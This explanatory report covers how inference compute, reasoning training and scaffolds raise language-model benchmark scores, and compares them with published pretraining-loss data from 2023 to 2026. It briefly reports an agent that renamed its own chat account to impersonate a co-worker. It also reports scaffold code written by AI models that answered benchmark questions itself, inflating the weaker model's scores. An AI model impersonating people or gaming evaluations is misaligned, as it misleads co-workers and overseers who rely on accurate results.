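McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much recognising a correct answer matters. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), they gave six leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI very large token budgets and let them submit up to 999 answers to each task. The models were told either whether each answer was correct or only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, repeated submission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Even the 9.3 figure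 overstates the practical gain, because a question counted as solved if any submission was right, whereas someone who doesn't know the answer has to choose one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks.

### How much comes from training and how much from longer answers

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two causes more cleanly than Ho and Berg had. He used the same two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For each benchmark, he plotted Claude 3.7's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, which gave a nearly straight line. He used that line to estimate what Claude 3.7 would have scored if it had written only as much as Claude 3.5. The gap between the two models at that length is the gain from training, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

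| Benchmark | Gain from training, at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock maths competition | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg credited training with everything that Claude 3.7 gained without extended thinking, including whatever came from its longer answers. Ord attributes that part of the gain to the longer answers instead, which is one reason his split is much more lopsided than theirs.

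The two kinds of gain have very different costs per task, because developers pay for training once but for longer reasoning with every answer. On the hardest level of MATH, the longest answers had about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's, so they cost about 30 times as much. Suppose a plain answer costs 1 cent, a reasoning answer costs 30 cents and the reasoning training costs $10 million. Longer reasoning then adds 29 cents to each answer. Training adds $1 per answer if the model answers 10 million questions, but only a tenth of a cent if it answers 10 billion.

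The straight line also makes it easy to miss how fast the compute grows. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that people have become excited about results like these because they misread the charts. On a logarithmic scale, each equal gain in score requires multiplying the compute again. A gain of 28 points for 30 times the tokens is about 19 points for each tenfold increase, so a second 19 points would take a hundred times the original number of tokens. In OpenAI's chart introducing o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the model's score on a maths competition from about 20 to 80 per cent. By Ord's reading, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score by about half as much.

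Ord's figures come from three benchmarks and one pair of models, and they rest on Ho and Berg's assumption about Claude 3.7's base model. If that assumption is wrong, the part due to reasoning training would be even smaller. The two gains also depend on each other, which is a more basic problem. Claude 3.5 would not have gained 28 points from writing 30 times as much, because it had not learned to use such a long chain. Ord accepts this and treats the ability to use long chains as the main benefit of reinforcement learning. The table therefore shows how much of the gain comes from a one-off cost and how much from a recurring one, but not how much would remain without the training. This split can also change over time, because developers can train the next model on the best long answers, which turns part of the recurring cost into a one-off cost.

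Cost per task can also rise because models are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this trend from models using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, a model that spends 50 cents on a five-minute job and one that spends $50 on an eight-hour job both cost about 6 per cent of the human price. The second costs a hundred times as much per task but is about as economical relative to human labour.

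The second trend is clearly real. For 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any tested agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, though the scatter is wide. Some of the apparently heavier reliance on inference therefore comes from longer tasks.

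### Scaling beyond the compute used in training

If longer answers bring most of the gain, it matters how much longer they can get before the gain stops. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two cases. Suppose a model never wrote more than 100,000 tokens on one problem during reinforcement learning. In the first case, extra tokens help up to about 100,000 and then stop helping. In the second, performance keeps rising at a million tokens or more, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 were of the first kind, and that developers began to master the second only in the year before his essay appeared in November 2026, perhaps only in some fields.

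Tillman uses a level N as his reference point, chosen so that 99 per cent of training compute went to tasks that each used N or less. The maximum length in training would be a poor reference point because one unusual problem could determine it. He describes a model's behaviour beyond N with two numbers.

The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* compares the gain beyond N with the gain one would expect if the earlier trend had continued. If f is a curve fitted to performance below N, and C is some larger amount of compute, the slope p is the number for which

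actual performance at C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Suppose N is 100,000 tokens, the model scores 50 per cent there, and its score up to that point rose 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Continuing that trend would give 60 per cent at a million tokens. The slope at that length is 1 if the model scores 60, 0.5 if it scores 55, and 0 if it still scores 50. If the score stops rising at 2 million tokens, the ceiling is 20 times N. Tillman expects the slope to fall as the compute gets further from N. He also suspects that many ceilings are between a thousand and a million times N, or don't exist.

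The best public support comes from AISI's tests with large budgets. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest of their six models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while the newer ones generally kept improving as the budget approached the limit of 10 million tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, about 8 per cent of tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the length of the tasks that the best models could finish 80 per cent of the time, from about two hours of human work to about fourteen.

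This fits Tillman's account but doesn't establish it. Outsiders don't know N for any of these models. If developers had begun training on much longer tasks, N would have risen and the curves would look the same without any extrapolation. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, when the models got no feedback, five of the six levelled off between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. A developer could settle the question by publishing how much compute its training tasks used, along with scores at much larger budgets.

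The distinction still affects forecasts. If the ceiling is low, a developer has to pay for another round of training on longer problems to get more out of reasoning. If it is high, the developer can spend a thousand times the usual amount running a finished model on a single important problem. Tillman therefore expects compute extrapolation to make the most impressive results arrive sooner and to make it harder to test models for dangerous abilities.

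### Why checkable work gains more

Checking helps in training, where rewards depend on it, and in repeated sampling, where it identifies the rare success. It helps most when a model can check its work partway through. In the twenty-step problem, with a 50 per cent chance of getting each step right, a model that learns only at the end whether it has succeeded needs about a million complete attempts, or 20 million steps. If it can test each step before going on, it needs two tries per step on average, or about 40 in all. This is probably why Tillman expects high ceilings in fields like maths and cybersecurity, where incremental progress is easy to recognise.

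The measurements mostly agree that extra tokens help most when models get feedback. AISI reports the strongest gains in coding, cybersecurity and maths, where models can test their work and recover from mistakes. On HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, McFadyen and colleagues found that going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. Without feedback, the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success rose with spending on Cybench, where a model has to break into a system and find hidden text as proof, but that more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher on a benchmark of defensive investigation.

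However, checking alone does not guarantee a gain. The coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro uses automatic tests, but raising its budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, apparently because the usual budget was already enough for most of what the models could solve. HealthBench scores barely changed with a larger budget, even when the models saw their scores after each answer. A model can see from its score that an answer is poor and still be unable to improve it.

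## How tools, agent loops and scaffolds raise performance

A model can draw only on its weights and the text in its prompt, however long it reasons. A scaffold can bring in new information and organise the model's work better. The gain from better organisation is hard to measure because a scaffold that organises the work usually also calls the model more often.

### What each part contributes

Tools supply facts and exact computation. A search engine finds a train timetable that changed last week, and a Python interpreter correctly multiplies two twelve-digit numbers. Feedback, such as the failing test on the web shop's profile page, reveals errors that the model could not have found by thinking alone.

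Memory carries state from one step to the next. When an agent logs in to a service, it receives an access token that it needs for every later request. If the scaffold drops the start of a long conversation to make room, the agent loses the token. A scaffold can prevent this by keeping such details in a file or a running summary. Several agents can also divide the work, so that each does a small job with only the relevant text in its prompt, but they can pass mistakes on to each other.

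### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and a task takes 50 steps that must all be right. The agent finishes the task with probability 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent.

Now add a check that catches 80 per cent of errors and allows one retry. A step succeeds if the first attempt is right, or if it is wrong, the check notices and the retry is right:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

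The whole task now succeeds with probability 0.988^50, or about 55 per cent. The model is no better at any single attempt. It repeats only about two steps overall, but the scaffold has to run the check fifty times.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s. If p is the chance of getting a step right, then

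number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 14 steps |
| 98.8% | 57 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |

Raising the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though it would barely change scores on a benchmark of short questions. This is true whether the gain comes from a scaffold, from reasoning or from a larger model.

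### When one error leads to another

These calculations assume that errors are independent, that all steps are equally hard, that a single uncorrected error ruins the task and that the check never rejects a correct step.

If errors are not independent, the true success rate can be much higher or lower. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 90 per cent of the steps right on the other half. It still gets 95 per cent of steps right on average, but it finishes about half of all 50-step tasks, compared with 8 per cent if errors were independent.

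An early error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models were almost always right on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter model answering without reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the experimenters put wrong totals into the earlier turns, the models, including the larger ones, made more mistakes later. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models.

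Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early but its symptoms appeared only much later. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. It suggests that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, for reasons researchers can't yet reliably predict.

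It may also be optimistic to assume that a check catches 80 per cent of errors. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a co-worker, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

They also had a Claude model read the full records of 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The first fault typically came less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't show how often checks work in general.

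### Correcting a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how well error correction can work under good conditions. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves.

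Each move went to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training. The call contained the position, the previous move and a general strategy, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold kept asking for answers until one of them led every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

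1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Suppose the model makes one error in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. If a move needs a two-vote lead to be chosen, the chance is 35 per cent, and with a three-vote lead it is 99.9 per cent. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

Voting can fail when the model keeps making the same mistake, and one move took 18 rounds. The scaffold discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning. Discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

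The method also required at least three model calls for every move. The experimenters supplied the strategy, and they acknowledge that a short conventional program could have solved the puzzle. The experiment shows that a scaffold can make a fallible model carry out a known procedure almost perfectly. In most office or programming work, however, nobody can list the steps in advance, and two good answers may not match word for word.

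### Experiments that change only the scaffold

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold around the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across nine simulated apps. The scaffold used the same model in three roles, with its weights unchanged. One copy chose the actions, a second summarised the history while preserving details such as access tokens, and a third used the apps' documentation to correct the proposed code. The third copy did not see the history, so that it would not repeat the first one's mistakes.

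The share of completed tasks rose from 5.4 to 8.9 per cent. It rose from 3.0 to 5.9 per cent for a version of the model compressed to fit more text into memory, and the corrector alone accounted for more than half of that gain. Failures caused by wrong parameters in requests to the apps fell from 29 to 15, but failures from missing or misnamed requests rose from 13 to 17 and planning failures from 43 to 54. The scaffold seems to have fixed some mechanical mistakes but not the model's weak planning. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes invented access tokens because it could not see the real ones.

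The benchmark has only 168 tasks, so these gains amount to six and five extra tasks, and the confidence intervals overlap. The baseline is also questionable, and a poor comparison set-up can make a scaffold look good. McClendon and colleagues mention another project in which the same model, without added memory, completed 15 per cent of tasks on average, well above even their scaffolded result. They attribute the difference to that project making four attempts per task. But averaging over four attempts doesn't raise the expected score, so the set-ups probably differed in some other way.

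Adding components to a scaffold can make it perform worse. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.233 out of 1 over ten repetitions with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components. On school maths, tools with structured reasoning and reflection solved 43 per cent of problems, compared with 24 per cent for all five and 22 per cent for tools alone.

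Liu calls this cross-component interference. On HotpotQA, though, adding up a fixed effect for each component accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in performance between combinations. The loss therefore comes mostly from components that lower performance on average, especially planning, and less from clashes between particular pairs. The experiment also put planning and memory at a disadvantage, because they were only extra instructions in the prompt and the agent had at most four steps, which left little to plan or remember.

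A scaffold can even do the work instead of the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had AI models, most of them strong, write scaffolds for weaker models in 72 runs. The test had 3,900 questions about what people in short scenes believe or want. Each scaffold-writing model saw 195 sample questions with answers and could write any program around the weaker model.

In 57 of the runs, the weaker model was GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 0.488 without a scaffold, but with one it averaged 0.763 and reached 0.912 in the best run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.619 without a scaffold.

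But much of the gain came from ordinary code that answered questions without consulting GPT-5.4 mini. Among the runs that recorded this, code answered about 94 per cent of the questions on the most regular of the four benchmarks. In one run, code written by Claude Opus 4.7 answered practically every question on all four and scored 0.879. That score measures how well Opus 4.7 understood the benchmarks, not how well GPT-5.4 mini can perform. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 0.681 with the scaffolds it wrote for itself, which is better evidence of how much organisation can help a model.

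Gemini 3.5 Flash had less to gain. Its score rose from 0.761 without scaffolds to an average of 0.871 with them, but every builder lowered its score on at least one of the four benchmarks.

### Better organisation or more inference

A scaffold may help because it organises the model's work better or because it makes the model do more of it. In the 50-step example, a check after each step raises the success rate to 55 per cent with about 52 attempted steps. An agent that repeated the whole task would need about ten full attempts, or 500 steps, for the same chance of at least one success. If the checks take little compute, most of that difference comes from better organisation.

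Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested four scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. Agents score higher for completing more levels and for using fewer actions relative to a human reference. In the plain scaffold, the model has instructions to keep going until it has finished. In the second, it has instructions to stop and report when it is unsure, after which a script sends only a prompt to continue. The third also automates the decision to restart after a lost game, and the fourth organises the whole process specifically for these games. None of them supplies extra rules or solutions.

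| Scaffold | GPT-5.5, high effort: score | Cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.6 | 9.4 | 89.6 | 15.3 |
| Stop and report | 34.9 | 14.2 | 91.0 | 18.0 |
| Scripted restarts | 45.9 | 42.2 | 93.3 | 18.9 |
| Built for these games | 53.2 | 64.1 | 97.9 | 26.3 |

Costs are in millions of tokens, weighted roughly by price. In all four combinations of model and effort that Rodionov tested, scaffolds that performed better also cost more. This doesn't prove that the extra inference caused the gain, because an agent that gets further in a game has more of it to play and so uses more tokens.

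Raising the reasoning effort alone was sometimes a more efficient use of tokens. At GPT-5.5's next higher effort setting, the plain scaffold scored 50.5 using 16.1 million tokens, beating the scripted restarts at the lower setting with less than half the tokens. The specialised scaffold scored 71.1 at the higher setting, but it used almost 64 million tokens, and Rodionov did not test the plain scaffold with that budget.

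Other experiments do find gains that don't come from extra inference. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes a web agent that turns sequences of clicks and keystrokes into reusable skills. The agent needed 12.4 basic actions per successful task, while three rival methods needed 14.3 to 16.9. Its lead held when all the methods had the same limit on actions. It also used 79,000 tokens per successful task, compared with 118,000 and 224,000 for two alternatives, although building the skills took about 500 model calls beforehand. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

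The two kinds of gain can also depend on each other. Voting on moves in the Towers of Hanoi used at least three times as many calls, but the extra calls helped only because the scaffold had split the task into single moves. If each call had covered many moves, two answers would rarely have matched, and the compute needed would have grown exponentially with the number of moves per call.

### Whether models absorb their scaffolds

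One objection is that scaffolds are temporary. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and developers now train models to reason at length without being told to. If developers train the benefits of other scaffolds into models in the same way, a forecaster who counts scaffolds separately could count the same gains twice.

In October, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) showed that there are limits to this. Given a map of one-way streets, a model might be able to say only whether a street leads directly from one junction to another. A simple program can still work out whether any route connects two distant places by calling the model repeatedly and keeping a list of the junctions it has reached. Each question is trivial, and the program needs to ask at most N² of them for a map with N junctions.

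Without the scaffold, the model has to read the whole map and answer by itself. Gai and colleagues prove that a model with a fixed number of layers and a short chain of reasoning can't do this correctly for every map, even if it can answer each question about a single street. A chain counts as short if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. The proof assumes that NL is not contained in TC⁰, a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. This means, roughly, that a fixed number of layers of simple parallel operations can't solve every route-finding problem of this kind.

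For an input of a million tokens, the logarithm is only about 20. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens, so the theorem doesn't rule out that they could do such a search themselves. In an experiment on arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, small models trained to write out only a few steps did far worse than the same models in a scaffold that checked each step. Accuracy jumped between 18 and 19 written steps, and with 19 or 20 the models matched the scaffold. Longer reasoning can therefore replace a scaffold when the chain is long enough for the computation and the model has learned to carry it out.

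Training can also enable a larger model to do the scaffold's work itself. On competition maths, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved about 31 per cent of problems in a single attempt. It solved 43.6 per cent with a scaffold of 85 calls, which generated 64 solutions and merged them in groups of four until one remained. After training on the scaffold's transcripts, the same model solved only about 36 per cent without the scaffold. A 4-billion-parameter model with the same kind of training closed the gap between unscaffolded and scaffolded performance.

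Scaffolds already appear to matter less than they did. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that GPT-4o's score on software repairs ranged from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6. The gap Liu found between the best combination of components and all five together also shrank on larger models and disappeared on Claude Haiku 4.5. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of software engineering for AI services, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored higher on average and cost less in a plain scaffold than in ones designed for them.

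*SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes only 0.3 per cent of the variation in success to the scaffold. But it attributes just 2.7 per cent to the choice of model, so this comparison could show little except the difference between easy and hard tasks.

Other results point the other way. On GAIA, whose questions require browsing and other tools, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found the largest spread in scores between scaffolds for the strongest Claude model tested, at 28 points on the harder questions. The spread was only 14 points in the study's main analysis, but still larger than the mid-sized Claude model's. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) compared five scaffolds on tasks involving banking rules. One model's score ranged from 82.1 to 93.6 per cent, while the choice of scaffold had no measurable effect on another's.

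Rodionov's results support both sides. GPT-5.6 Sol in the plain scaffold beat GPT-5.5 in the best scaffold, at about a quarter of the cost. The specialised scaffold's advantage over the plain one also shrank from 25.6 points with GPT-5.5 at high effort to 8.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the plain scaffold left only 10.4 points to gain. The specialised scaffold gained about four fifths of those points, compared with about a third of the points GPT-5.5 had left.

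The objection is strongest for scaffolds that give a model instructions for planning, formatting its answers or recovering from simple mistakes, since developers can train these skills into the weights. It is much weaker for tools and tests. A better model may need fewer searches and test runs, but it still has to open a file to get its contents.

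## Whether capability outran pretraining from 2023 to 2026

Most controlled experiments on reasoning and scaffolds use small models. The leading companies have records for much larger ones, but for years outsiders could see only the benchmark scores. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and in December Anthropic did the same for its models back to the first Claude. Anyone can now check whether capability rose while pretraining hardly improved, as one would expect if reasoning and tools raise capability as much as a large multiple of pretraining compute would. They can also check whether progress sped up once reasoning models arrived.

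### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

Pachocki released OpenAI's figures to support a proposal for shared limits on loss. They give the log-perplexity of 13 base models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that was held out of training. Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the series, with a break in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the method of fitting the trend.

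The differences are small in absolute terms because code is easy to predict. GPT-4o's loss is about 0.904, equivalent on average to choosing among 2.47 equally likely tokens. GPT-4.5's loss is about 0.876, or 2.40 tokens. An improvement of that size takes 15 months at the earlier rate and about two months at the rate since February 2026.

OpenAI plotted loss against release dates. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute, because without that plot nobody can say how much of the improvement came from scale. Better data can lower the loss too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Improvements in data were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and improvements in the models to a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations,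 a tiny fraction of what it takes to train a leading model. But leading models may also owe less to compute than people assume. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, says that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations each to train, and many took far less. The loss series therefore reflects everything that improves pretraining, of which compute is only one part.

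### Nearly equal loss, very different scores

Don't Worry About the Vase argued against loss as a measure of capability by comparing GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart with similar losses. On the version of the ECI that Epoch AI used in September 2026, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and GPT-5.2 scores 153.3. GPT-4's score is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 120.8 to 130.1, but even the top of that interval is more than 21 points below the bottom of GPT-5.2's. Under the ECI formula, the two scores correspond to expected results of 2 per cent for GPT-4 and 84 per cent for GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI, the benchmark with the steep slope.

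GPT-4o and o3, released less than a year apart, are a second pair. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, uses this pair in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). His scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. The table combines the rounded losses and AECI scores listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) with the ECI scores from September.

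| Model | Released | Loss | ECI | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.8 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.7 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.6 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 147.1 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, scores rose by 18 points on one index and 22 on the other, while the loss changed by 0.002. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Scores from different versions of the index should not be subtracted from one another, because they differ slightly. For instance, an earlier Epoch AI release gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0. These differences are only a point or two, too small to explain gaps of 18 or 27.

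The GPT-4 comparison has a technical weakness that the GPT-4o one lacks. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how text is split into tokens, and OpenAI changed its method after GPT-4 but before GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Suppose the old method splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model has a loss of 0.90 per token, or 900 in total. If the new method splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model has a loss of 0.947 per token. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. If it doesn't, pretraining improved more between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 than the chart suggests.

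The loss figures describe base models, not o1 after reasoning training, so equal loss suggests that o1 was built on GPT-4o's base model or one just as good. That supports Ho and Berg's guess about where o1 came from, which their estimate of a tenfold compute-equivalent gain depends on. It also means that better pretraining can explain very little of the 14-point gap between GPT-4o and o1.

The comparison is even closer for models with published weights, because outsiders know which ones share a base. DeepSeek's R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the ECI than the plain V3, released a month earlier. Alibaba released two updated versions of its largest Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the one that reasons at length scores 5.7 points higher than the other. The 90 per cent intervals don't overlap in either pair. Both gaps are less than half the gap between GPT-4o and o1. This may be partly because the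 plain versions had already learned something from reasoning data in their own post-training, and partly because OpenAI improved more than reasoning between its two models. Still, six points is about as much as the best plain models used to gain in a year.

### GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training

OpenAI made GPT-4.5 larger than GPT-4o and pretrained it better, but did not train it to reason at length. It scored about 9 ECI points more than GPT-4o, so the extra pretraining did help. But o1, released ten weeks before GPT-4.5 and built on a worse base model, scored 5 points more than GPT-4.5, and o3, released seven weeks after it, scored 9 points more. On Anthropic's index, o3 leads GPT-4.5 by 12 points.

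In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI made more progress by teaching a model of GPT-4o's quality to reason than by pretraining a better one. This is the most direct evidence available that reasoning gains can arrive faster than pretraining gains, but it does not show whether they took less compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, and the ECI is weighted towards questions with checkable answers and sets no common limit on how much a model may write.

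GPT-4.1, a model that doesn't reason at length and is much cheaper to use than GPT-4.5, matched GPT-4.5's score within two months. So even among such models, something other than size was substantially improving performance.

This doesn't make GPT-4.5 a failure of scale, because it had a good base model but little of the post-training that OpenAI later developed. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has a similar loss to GPT-4.5. With 14 more months of work on everything after pretraining, GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, which is 21 points more than GPT-4.5 and 5 more than GPT-5.2, which had a worse base model.

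### Fourteen points a year against six

Comparisons between pairs of models can be cherry-picked, so it helps to look at the whole frontier. Epoch AI fitted one line to ten plain models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, each of which had the highest ECI of any plain model when it came out. It fitted another to thirteen reasoning models chosen in the same way, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The plain models gained 6 points a year and the reasoning models 14. The reasoning line also started higher, at 137.3 on the day o1-mini came out, when the plain line was at about 132.6.

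Comparing reasoning models with plain ones is closer to a before-and-after comparison than to a comparison of two groups over the same period. The lines overlap for less than six months, and Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model. The faster line therefore also reflects anything else that changed around the end of 2024, such as better data or larger budgets.

The starting point also matters. GPT-4 scores 13 points more than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a trend line that begins at GPT-4 begins just after a large jump. Epoch AI left out models from before 2023, and including them might make the earlier period look less slow. The evidence for the later, faster rate is stronger, because that rate has lasted for almost two years and thirteen record-holding models from three companies.

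Epoch AI had earlier looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at work under such tight limits. If so, the result favours reasoning training over a general improvement as the cause, since a general improvement should have shown up on WeirdML too. However, WeirdML is only one benchmark, and its difficulty may have hidden an acceleration.

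### Anthropic's series

Anthropic's record looks similar for the same period. Kaplan answered OpenAI's publication with a loss curve for Claude. According to Techkoll, he writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved capability but barely changed loss. His example is three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly the same loss and AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. (Claude 3.6 is the common name for the October 2024 update of 3.5.) The larger jump came with 3.7, the only one of the three with extended thinking.

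Each company measured loss on its own code, so 0.90 at OpenAI and 0.90 at Anthropic would not mean the same thing. Only the slopes are comparable, as oaoage notes. Both companies chose what to publish, and Anthropic published in support of an argument that loss alone is a poor basis for limits. But 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives OpenAI's models as Kaplan's first examples, and a chief scientist who was arguing the opposite published the OpenAI losses. ECI scores for those models that Anthropic did not produce are within two points of Anthropic's own scores.

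At Anthropic, loss and capability sometimes improve together. The company's curves end with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model shows a large drop in loss and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

### Why the break of 2026 is missing from the capability indices

Up to the end of 2025, the record fits the argument well, because loss is nearly flat while capability climbs. In 2026, OpenAI's loss begins to fall several times faster, but the ECI continues on its earlier trend. Techkoll reports that METR's index, the MCI, shows no break at that point either. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the MCI only weeks earlier.

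The ECI followed a steady trend. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June, predicts a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026. The best model on Epoch AI's list, which OpenAI released that day, scored 166.

A rough calculation suggests how large the missing break in ECI scores is. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and ECI rose by about 9 points. At that ratio, the old fall in loss of 0.022 a year corresponds to 7 points a year, which is close to the trend for plain models. The new fall of 0.156 a year would correspond to almost 50. Pretraining alone should therefore have added about 28 points between early February and early September 2026, but OpenAI's best score rose by about 10. One pair of models is a poor basis for the ratio, and later falls in loss may add fewer points. But to explain the gap, the ratio would have to be too high by a factor of almost three, even if reasoning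 and tools had added nothing in those months.

METR's researchers offered an explanation in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in the quality of their base model and in how well they use extra output tokens. Better use of tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model hardly changes, and the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. Both indices let models write as much as they like, so they measure the combined effect. As an invented example, suppose better use of tokens added 12 points to an index in 2025 and better pretraining added 2, while the figures for 2026 were 4 and 10. The index would rise by 14 points in both years and would not show the shift.

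This explanation depends on a coincidence, because one source of progress had to slow down just as the other sped up, and by about the same amount. That could happen if OpenAI moved staff and computing power from one to the other, but no published figures show that it did. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by scoring all 13 models with the same small allowance of output tokens. If the explanation is right, the break in loss should reappear in the scores.

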